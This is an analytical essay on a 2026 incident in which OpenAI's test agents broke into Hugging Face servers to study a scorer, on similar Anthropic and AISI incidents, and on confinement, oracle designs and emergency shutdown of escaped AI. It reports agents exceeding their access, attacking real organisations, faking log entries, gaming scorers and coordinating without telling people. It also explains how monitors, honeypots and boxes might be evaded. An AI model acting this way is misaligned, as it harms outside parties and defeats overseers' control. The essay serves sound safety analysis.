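The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference between the reports doesn't mean much, because the two motives overlap and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

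### Cooperation between copies

In both *AI 2027* and the CFG scenario, misaligned AIs cooperate against people. The agents at OpenAI were far less capable than those AIs, and nobody had set them up to work together on this test. They still divided up the work, made rules for vetoing one another's plans, and began signing messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

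Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The agents often cooperated clumsily, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when they have an official tool for it, and thinks they kept doing so in settings without the tool. That would help explain the cooperation, but many developers now train agents to work in teams, so other models could behave similarly.

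A few agents refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical", and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because that would be social engineering. The second agent had the same name as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

None of the agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered doing so, and none in which it tried. This weakens the hope that a large conspiracy of AIs would fail because a few would report it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that all would stay silent would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. But copies of one model don't decide independently. Whatever keeps one quiet will probably keep most quiet, so adding more copies provides little protection.

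The agents also saw no obvious way to reach a person, and some reasoned that reporting problems was not their task. Developers could give agents a way to report problems and train them to use it. This would take little effort and might have stopped the attack.

### Harmful means to a narrow end

The incident is good evidence for instrumental convergence, at least for access and resources. Of the 100 attackers that METR's AI agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

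The evidence that the agents had lasting aims is much weaker. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* plans to build a successor loyal to itself, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test, or to help others pass it. Neither report suggests that they would have sought power after the test. However, their work could outlast them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI.

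The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, which is much easier than running a copy of the model there. Neither report describes a copy surviving outside OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an AI could keep itself running without its developer.

The incident provides even less evidence about resistance to shutdown. The agents that stopped on 12 July seem to have had no warning, and some that lost access to Hugging Face waited or told the board. OpenAI had shut down the research model by late July, and its report mentions no resistance. Some agents volunteered for "permadeath", which suggests that these agents did not put their own survival first. But a group can be hard to stop even if each member is expendable, because the others can carry on the work.

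METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% faked some entries in small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they also tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant to deceive people. They described their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI had monitors that could read this reasoning but had not turned them on for these tests. Sable escapes notice by hiding its abilities, whereas these agents hardly hid at all, and OpenAI still took nine days to connect them to the intrusion.

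### Environments left open

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left them online, so they did not break out of any isolation.

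The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in all four of its runs and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems then ran. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

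In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

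Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the AISI agents did not need to escape, because they could already do more than they were authorized to do. Anthropic's agents could too, though that was an accident. These cases are evidence of how agents behave when nothing stops them, not of whether a properly sealed environment would hold. Only OpenAI's agents defeated controls built to contain them. Even that distinction is not absolute, since the first message board required no break-in. OpenAI had given the agents access to the shared service and hadn't expected them to communicate through it.

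Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking whether the machines were online. OpenAI would have had to find software flaws that nobody knew about, or add enough separate barriers that one flaw would not matter.

### A security lapse, a product of training or a forerunner of worse

Some critics, including Tucker, Dignum and Ericson in their reply to the UN panel, regard the incident mainly as a failure of corporate oversight. There is plenty of evidence for this, since OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert and left its best monitors off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that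 ordinary ChatGPT users get.

These figures probably overstate how well OpenAI's monitors work, because the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from this same incident. They may do worse on the next one, especially if it involves agents that don't explain what they are doing.

Better security would have stopped the attack, but OpenAI says that so many agents attempted it partly because of their training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded it for a correct answer and so, as in the coin experiment, rewarded the wrong behaviour. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried more often to probe forbidden parts of the environment, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common.

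OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in the subtitle of her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot we get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the incident to argue for slowing AI development. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether this summer's incidents were a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted anything.

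The first two explanations are compatible. Training made the agents likely to attempt the attack, and weak security let them succeed. The risk of a worse incident depends on whether developers fix both problems faster than agents improve. A more capable agent might well have realised that the scorer made no second check, and so never attacked Hugging Face. It might also have attacked and left a less obvious trail.

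### How far the investigation could see

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. This excluded the first messages in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Almost all public information about the missed warnings and the training therefore comes from OpenAI.

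METR's data covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during the week of the attack. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an attacker's description of its own code was deceptive. METR caught no outright lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them. The investigators also had no access to the main research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other situations.

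OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that it therefore shouldn't be called independent. METR took no payment and says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about the text. The report contains enough embarrassing detail to show that OpenAI did not control its findings, though the company did control which questions the report answered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. If this became routine, companies would have less say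 over the scope of investigations.

### Faster responses, late detection

OpenAI has promised to isolate its test environments with several independent barriers, so that a single flaw no longer lets an agent escape. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. New training is supposed to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

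When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attackers took about eleven hours to get from reading Hugging Face's files to running commands on its servers. The rule may matter more than the better monitors, because OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the attack and decided that nothing needed to stop. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing.

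The rule is useless if no alert comes. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, Institute for Security and Technology, 3 December 2026) argues that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace. The other incidents support this. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, but they had already been misbehaving for three days, since 25 July. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. When it contacted two of the organisations that its models had broken into, neither had noticed.

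Detection may also get harder. The monitors OpenAI now relies on would have worked in July because the agents wrote out their plans in words that people and other models could read. Those monitors would be far less useful against an AI like Agent-3 or Sable, which reasons in strings of numbers.

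## Confinement: sealed systems, question-answering systems and the limits of proof

Developers could confine an AI far more tightly than OpenAI confined its agents. Confinement means running a system in a closed environment with restricted inputs and outputs. Researchers developed most confinement proposals before ChatGPT existed, with much more capable systems in mind.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "capability control" to mean limiting what an AI can do, which Carlsmith calls option control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists Bostrom's four kinds. Boxing isolates the system, stunting limits it to poor hardware or data, and tripwires shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Incentives make it depend on rewards that people control, although an AI might not trust people to deliver them.

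### Isolation

Physical isolation is the simplest part of confinement. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a computer inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an electronic lock, but couldn't break down a wall if it controlled no moving parts.

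Cutting a computer off from every network, known as air-gapping, is not enough. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set six requirements for a container in which developers can safely test an AI of unknown ability:

- It blocks every channel the developers didn't intend, including radio interference and data left over from earlier tests.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that developers see what the AI is really computing.
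- It has tripwires that the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
- It lets developers repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
- It allows them to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- It keeps tests that run at the same time from communicating.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the others. Staff also tend to undermine the gap by connecting systems to get around technical problems. OpenAI's test failed the last requirement when agents used a shared service as a message board.

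Babcock and colleagues use a video game to show why an AI without the goal of escaping might still break out. Players have found bugs in *Super Mario* games that let them run their own code. An AI trained to maximise its score could use such a bug to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's memory. If the software that reads the score accepts larger numbers, the AI could raise its score further by breaking into that software too, and it would then be running code on a server. Developers would want to test for this behaviour before trusting the AI, but the test might allow it to escape.

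Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers of confinement because any single barrier may have an undiscovered flaw. Alarms in the outer layers would detect an AI that had broken through an inner one. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) develops this idea into four levels of defence modelled on a nuclear power station. Developers start with a safe design, then limit the AI's abilities and watch for betrayal, then isolate it, and finally prepare ways to stop it if it escapes.

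Four independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only one time in 10,000. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI can get through any barrier its developers know how to build. The chance of escape is then about 1%, a hundred times higher, and a fifth barrier would hardly change it. Turchin accepts a version of this limit. He thinks more than 50 separate measures might together hold a human-level AI, but probably not a superintelligence.

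### Limits on ability and tripwires

Turchin argues that the main purpose of confinement is to stop an AI from improving itself so much that no box can hold it. Similarly, a nuclear power station is safe because its operators keep the chain reaction at a steady level, not because the station could contain a nuclear explosion. Confinement makes secret self-improvement harder. For example, an AI that built a working model of itself would more than double its use of computing power, which its operators could notice.

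This advice conflicts with what the leading developers are doing, since they want AI to help build better AI. A developer could still confine the system doing the research, but would then have to decide what to do with a new design it doesn't fully understand.

Tripwires are automatic checks that the AI is behaving as it should. Turchin wants them to catch the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an apparently cooperative AI starts acting against its owners. Turchin reasons that an AI cannot hide its plans before it has decided to hide them, so that decision might be visible for a moment. The moment could last a millisecond, and the monitor would have to read the AI's thoughts to catch it. If training rewarded answers that looked good, an AI might also learn concealment gradually and never have an openly treacherous thought.

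A honeypot is a tripwire with bait, such as extra computing power in a place the AI is forbidden to enter. Armstrong considers honeypots useful early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. Avoiding the bait therefore doesn't prove that an AI is obedient.

Developers can also limit how often they use a powerful AI. If each use has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, Turchin calculates that the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is about 90%. At 10,000 uses it falls to 37%, and at 100,000 it is below 0.01%. Chatbot users worldwide send more than 100,000 messages every minute. The calculation assumes the risk is the same each time, but an AI trying to escape would wait for a good opportunity.

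### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. Armstrong's best argument for building one is that people who disagree about politics or religion could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. If the same people were building an AI to act in the world, each group would want to give it different values.

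An oracle still affects the world through its answers. It could hide a flaw in a new technology, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore assume that the oracle wants to escape more than anything else, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually persuade or trick someone into releasing it. They propose two designs that might be safe even under these assumptions.

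The counterfactual oracle gets rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose investors ask it to predict a company's profit. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the company to report its profit, and scores the prediction automatically. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with no reward before the investors see its answer. Its reward is

R = E × S(F, o),

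where E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true profit, and S is a score such as −(F − o)² that rewards accuracy. Manipulating the investors gains it nothing, because its reward is zero whenever they read the answer. It does best by predicting honestly, as though nobody will ever see the prediction.

The drawback is that people see most of the predictions and may act on them. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing a forecast changed a fictional company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6 and the oracle forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts remained wrong.

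The design also works only for questions whose answers a machine can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, researchers must be prepared to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer. The oracle must also pursue only its reward, and training may not produce such an oracle, just as it didn't produce an agent that pursued coins.

### A yes or no compared with a complete design

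The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. At the extreme, it can answer only yes or no, and it is hard to see how it could use either answer to persuade anyone to release it.

A laboratory seeking a drug for a new disease could ask a yes-or-no oracle whether a particular molecule will work, but the researchers would have to think of the molecule themselves. Twenty answers can pick out one of 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates. A less restricted oracle could return a molecule that nobody had thought of, with instructions for making it. A 10,000-character answer, at eight bits per character, contains 80,000 bits. Such an answer gives the researchers far more help, but it also gives the oracle far more room to include a delayed toxic effect or a persuasive message.

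Developers could extract the same design through 80,000 yes-or-no questions, but it would have the same hidden flaw. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a smaller example in which any message of up to five bits is safe, but combining five-bit answers from two oracles could produce a dangerous ten-bit answer. They would avoid this by having developers check and reward each answer before asking for the next, but half a drug design usually can't be tested.

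Limiting the length of an oracle's answers conflicts with limiting the number of times it is used. Turchin suggests asking a powerful oracle just once, for the code of a narrower AI that would then search for life-extending drugs. Asking once uses very little of the total risk he would accept, but the answer is a long program that people would have to check.

The danger of a long answer depends mostly on how well people can check it. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but most answers cannot be checked this way. Even opening an answer can be risky. Babcock and colleagues point out that an image could contain an attack on the software that displays it.

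Armstrong suggests testing a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them. If 1,000 tested answers are all correct, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. However, they can test only answers they could have worked out themselves, given enough time. An oracle could answer those questions honestly and lie about harder ones. Armstrong would also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, since they would probably not all tell the same lie. The oracles would need to be quite different from each other, because copies of one model might well tell the same lie.

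Babcock and colleagues classify confinement as light, medium or heavy according to how much it reduces an AI's performance, convenience and usefulness. They count restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers as heavy. Today's developers could hardly sell a system restricted in this way, since customers pay for agents that write software and use the internet. Researchers in a separate field called AI control look for ways to get useful work out of models that may be untrustworthy, without restricting them this much. Turchin adds that confinement protects the world only from the AIs that people choose to confine. A company that confined its AI well could lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

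### Can an AI talk its way out?

Somebody has to read an oracle's answers and decide whether to trust it with more freedom. In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that this person is a weak point. He offered to play the AI in a text chat with people who were sure that no AI could persuade them to release it. These gatekeepers had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 or $20 if they didn't let him out. The first two both released him. He later played three games for thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

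He has never revealed what he said because, he says, people who read a transcript would insist that the same arguments wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from learning much from the games. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that another player, Tuxedage, won a game, played two more to find out whether the win was due to skill or luck, and lost both.

The gatekeepers weren't a random sample of people, but even if they had been, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The rules Yudkowsky wrote after his second game also make the gatekeeper's job harder than it needs to be. A single gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and can't consult colleagues. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can announce that it has supplied one. But a real superintelligence would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky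 and might have a real cure to offer. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They refute the claim that a determined person could never be talked into releasing the AI, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often it would happen.

Evidence about persuasion in general is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking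 to people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

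This supports restricting an oracle's output even when it needs to say more than a single yes or no. A gatekeeper who reads a few short messages a day should be harder to persuade than one who chats freely. But the experiment doesn't show that short messages from a superintelligence would be safe, because the models in it were far less capable.

The participants also had little reason to resist. A guard ordered never to open a box has much more reason to resist than someone with a mild opinion about a policy, and the experiments don't show how often such a guard would give in. Hackenburg and colleagues list persuasion of human auditors as a risk from misaligned AI. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A waiting period before any decision to release an AI might therefore help, though nobody has measured how much the effect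 fades in a week. Developers could also require agreement from several people, including some who have never talked to the AI.

Such rules would protect against a sudden change of mind, but they would do less against an AI that was helpful every day for two years, until its developers gave it more access for ordinary business reasons. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power this way, without having to trick anyone into releasing it.

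### The proof that no perfect harm-checker exists

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can examine an AI and correctly decide, in every case, whether it is safe to run. A program therefore can't be a perfect substitute for human gatekeepers, who may be unreliable. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

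It is sometimes obvious whether a program will halt, as with one that counts down from ten and then stops. Other cases are harder. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and stops if it finds one, would halt. Mathematicians now have a proof of the hypothesis, so they know the program will run forever.

In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could write a program C that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. C then does the opposite, running forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When C is given its own text, H's answer about C must therefore be wrong, so H cannot exist.

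Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Suppose a checker called Harm could decide correctly, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Use it on HaltHarm.
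5. If Harm returns "yes", T halts. If it returns "no", T runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

If T searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, the checker has to settle the hypothesis before it can classify HaltHarm correctly.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies the undecidability of the halting problem to superintelligence. It assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It concludes that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case.

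### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is correct, but "cannot be contained" implies much more than it establishes. The same proof would apply to a checker for ordinary office software. A more general result, Rice's theorem, shows that no procedure can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program, such as whether the program ever prints the letter X. People still use software safely. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening phone apps won't start a nuclear war, yet billions of people open them.

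Their definition of containment is also demanding. A control strategy has to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. Developers don't need the second requirement. They could use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Before November, this checker would have rejected the version of HaltHarm that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The rejection would have been a false alarm, since the search never ends and the program never harms anyone, but it would have done no damage.

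Some programming languages already work this way, rejecting code that might misuse memory even though some of it would have been fine. The difficulty is building a checker that approves enough programs to be useful. One that rejects every program is safe but useless, and one that can approve only very simple programs, such as the software in a pocket calculator, is not much better.

Confining an AI in a box also doesn't require predicting what it will do, because a machine with no way to send messages can't send one, whatever program it runs. Developers could try to prove that the box works, which is a much narrower task than proving that the AI is harmless. Even this proof would rest on assumptions about the hardware. Babcock and colleagues cite an attack called RowHammer, in which an ordinary-looking computation disturbs a memory chip and changes data that the program has no permission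 to access.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make the main constructive reply. The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but developers choose which programs to build. They could start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They could also ensure that the system always halts, for example by limiting its number of steps.

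A single pass through an ordinary neural network already halts because it involves a fixed number of calculations, so developers could in principle try every possible input and check every output. But an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Making the system halt turns an impossible problem into one that is solvable but would take far too long, so "resolve" in the title overstates the result.

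The same gap appears in the objection that real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. A computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and a checker could run it until it either halted or repeated a state. Melo and colleagues reply that the checker would need a far larger computer, and checking that computer would require an even larger one.

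Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest a faster method, checking each output as the AI produces it. A program called a judge replaces any output that fails the check with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, without requiring anyone to understand the AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, warns that running a model repeatedly, as an agent does, can break the guarantee. The agent may never stop, and the judge has assessed only single outputs. A step limit would make the agent stop, but outputs that are safe separately may still be dangerous together, as with the two five-bit oracles.

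The hardest part is writing the judge, the program that checks for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification, which proves that software meets a precise specification, can help with superintelligence. It works for narrow systems such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. They may be too pessimistic about systems built for narrower jobs, but nobody knows how to define "harms people" precisely enough for a program to check it. A judge could reliably block any email containing a known computer virus, but it would also have to recognise a thousand polite, accurate emails that together persuaded an official to make a terrible decision.

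## Emergency response: stopping an AI that is already out of control

If an AI gets past every barrier around it, people can still try to cut off the computers, networks and power it needs. Researchers have studied this kind of emergency response much less than confinement. One of the fullest plans so far is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published in May 2026. It starts once somebody knows that an AI is out of control and does not cover detection. That is a large omission, since detection took days or months in several incidents in 2026.

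### Costly or impossible, accidental or deliberate

Bengio and colleagues count an AI as out of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher plans separately for the two cases. A response plan can't help when regaining control is impossible, so people can only make such cases rarer in advance. For example, people might have no way to stop an AI that ran a million robots. But if each robot needed a new authorisation code from people every week to keep working, people could shut the robots down by withholding the codes, though this would seriously harm everyone who relied on them.

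He then divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because of interactions among many systems or because they depend too much on AI. He counts gradual disempowerment as accidental.

For both causes, Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, depending on how severe the incident is.

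| Class | What it interrupts | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, pauses for human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, defensive AI |
| 1 | Some important infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, limits on computing | Shutting down networks and computing sites, with help from other countries |
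| 2 | Essential infrastructure over wide areas | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting off power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are vague. The step from class 0 to class 1 is probably large, because an AI that has spread beyond a single data centre is more likely to be in many places than in two or three.

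Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a different scale. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and compared 12 concrete scenarios by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that do too little economic damage to count as national-level events in a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The OpenAI incident would probably be a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that without clear definitions, people will raise false alarms over minor events and officials will come to see loss of control as far-fetched.

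### Circuit-breakers and escalation

A circuit-breaker acts automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when conditions become unsafe. Circuit-breakers suit accidents, which may happen too fast for people to intervene and which end once the systems involved stop affecting one another. In an accident, nothing is trying to get around the breaker, so engineers can find the fault, fix it and reset the breaker. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the system if the breaker itself stops working.

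An adversary can adapt to a fixed rule and may still be dangerous after its activity seems to have stopped. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends an escalating response in which people choose each step, more senior officials authorise the more harmful ones, and every measure stays in force until investigators verify that the threat has gone. The idea comes from Cold War strategists, who described ladders of increasingly severe action. They intended these partly as signals to an enemy, whereas the main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate and settle who has to approve it.

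Governments and companies could install many circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. Escalation needs the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security.

It may be hard to tell an accident from an attack, and Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how. OpenAI's agents broke into other computers, as an adversary would, but only to pass a test. Shutting down their shared message board would have been a typical use of a circuit-breaker. Because tripping a class 0 breaker causes little disruption, it makes sense to trip one first and keep the system off until somebody has ruled out an adversary.

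### A run on electricity

As an example of an accident, suppose factories, hospitals and data centres all use AI agents to buy electricity. One agent expects a shortage and buys extra. The price rises, other agents take this as a sign of a shortage and buy more, and orders grow by 20% a minute. If officials took half an hour to agree on a response, orders could reach about 237 times their normal level (1.2³⁰). A circuit-breaker that suspended automated buying when orders reached twice their normal level would act after four minutes.

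That would be a class 0 response. If the same agents also controlled when machines and batteries switched on, regulators might have to shut them down across the country, which would be class 1. A class 2 response would disconnect the country's grid from its neighbours' as well. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm.

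Engineers would then change the rule that made the agents imitate one another and restart them in a mode where they could recommend purchases but not make them. If the breaker worked after four minutes, the event would not count as loss of control in the narrow sense.

### A copy outside the data centre

An adversarial case might begin when a developer discovers that a capable model has secretly copied itself to computers elsewhere. Gruetzemacher classifies such cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A capable AI that has just escaped still depends on a few computers that people can identify. A year later it might be running parts of the banking system, and removing it would be far harder. Many copies of a much weaker AI could also be hard to remove if they had spread widely enough.

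In the first hours, the developer could switch off its own copies of the AI and ask the owners of any other computers running it to do the same. If copies had reached several cloud companies, governments could order those companies to shut down whole regions and have network operators isolate the rest. These measures would have to stay in place until investigators had found every copy. Cutting off power nationwide would be a last resort, for when the AI was about to take permanent control.

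If the number of copies of the AI doubled every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. A two-day dispute over who was in charge would leave responders with 256 times as many copies to find.

### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide, roughly in order of how much harm people would do by shutting them down:

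1. Data centres run the AI.
2. Networks let it spread and let its copies coordinate.
3. Autonomous robots let it act physically without people's help.
4. Factories and other production sites supply new chips, robots and spare parts.
5. Power stations and grids keep everything else working.

Containment has to stop the AI from operating freely, but doesn't have to destroy it. Responders may not know which computers the AI is using, so they might have to shut down a lot of unrelated infrastructure.

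The AI may still exist after containment, and restoring the infrastructure could then make it a threat again. Gruetzemacher calls the step between containment and restoration "threat neutralization". Suppose 20 copies remain and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be much safer but would take far longer, and the shutdown would do more harm the longer it lasted.

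Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could wreck supply chains, and that widespread power cuts could affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care. He gives no figure for the cost of recovery. Recovery also has to leave people able to govern themselves and change course, so restoring a country's electricity while keeping it under emergency rule would be a poor recovery.

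### Acting worldwide at short notice

Most of these measures work only where the authorities can reach the computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use quickly and alone if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how effective they would be.

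The most extreme proposal is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The main targets, large data centres, might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold and they may have similar protection. The pulses could do more damage to power grids, which people also need. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

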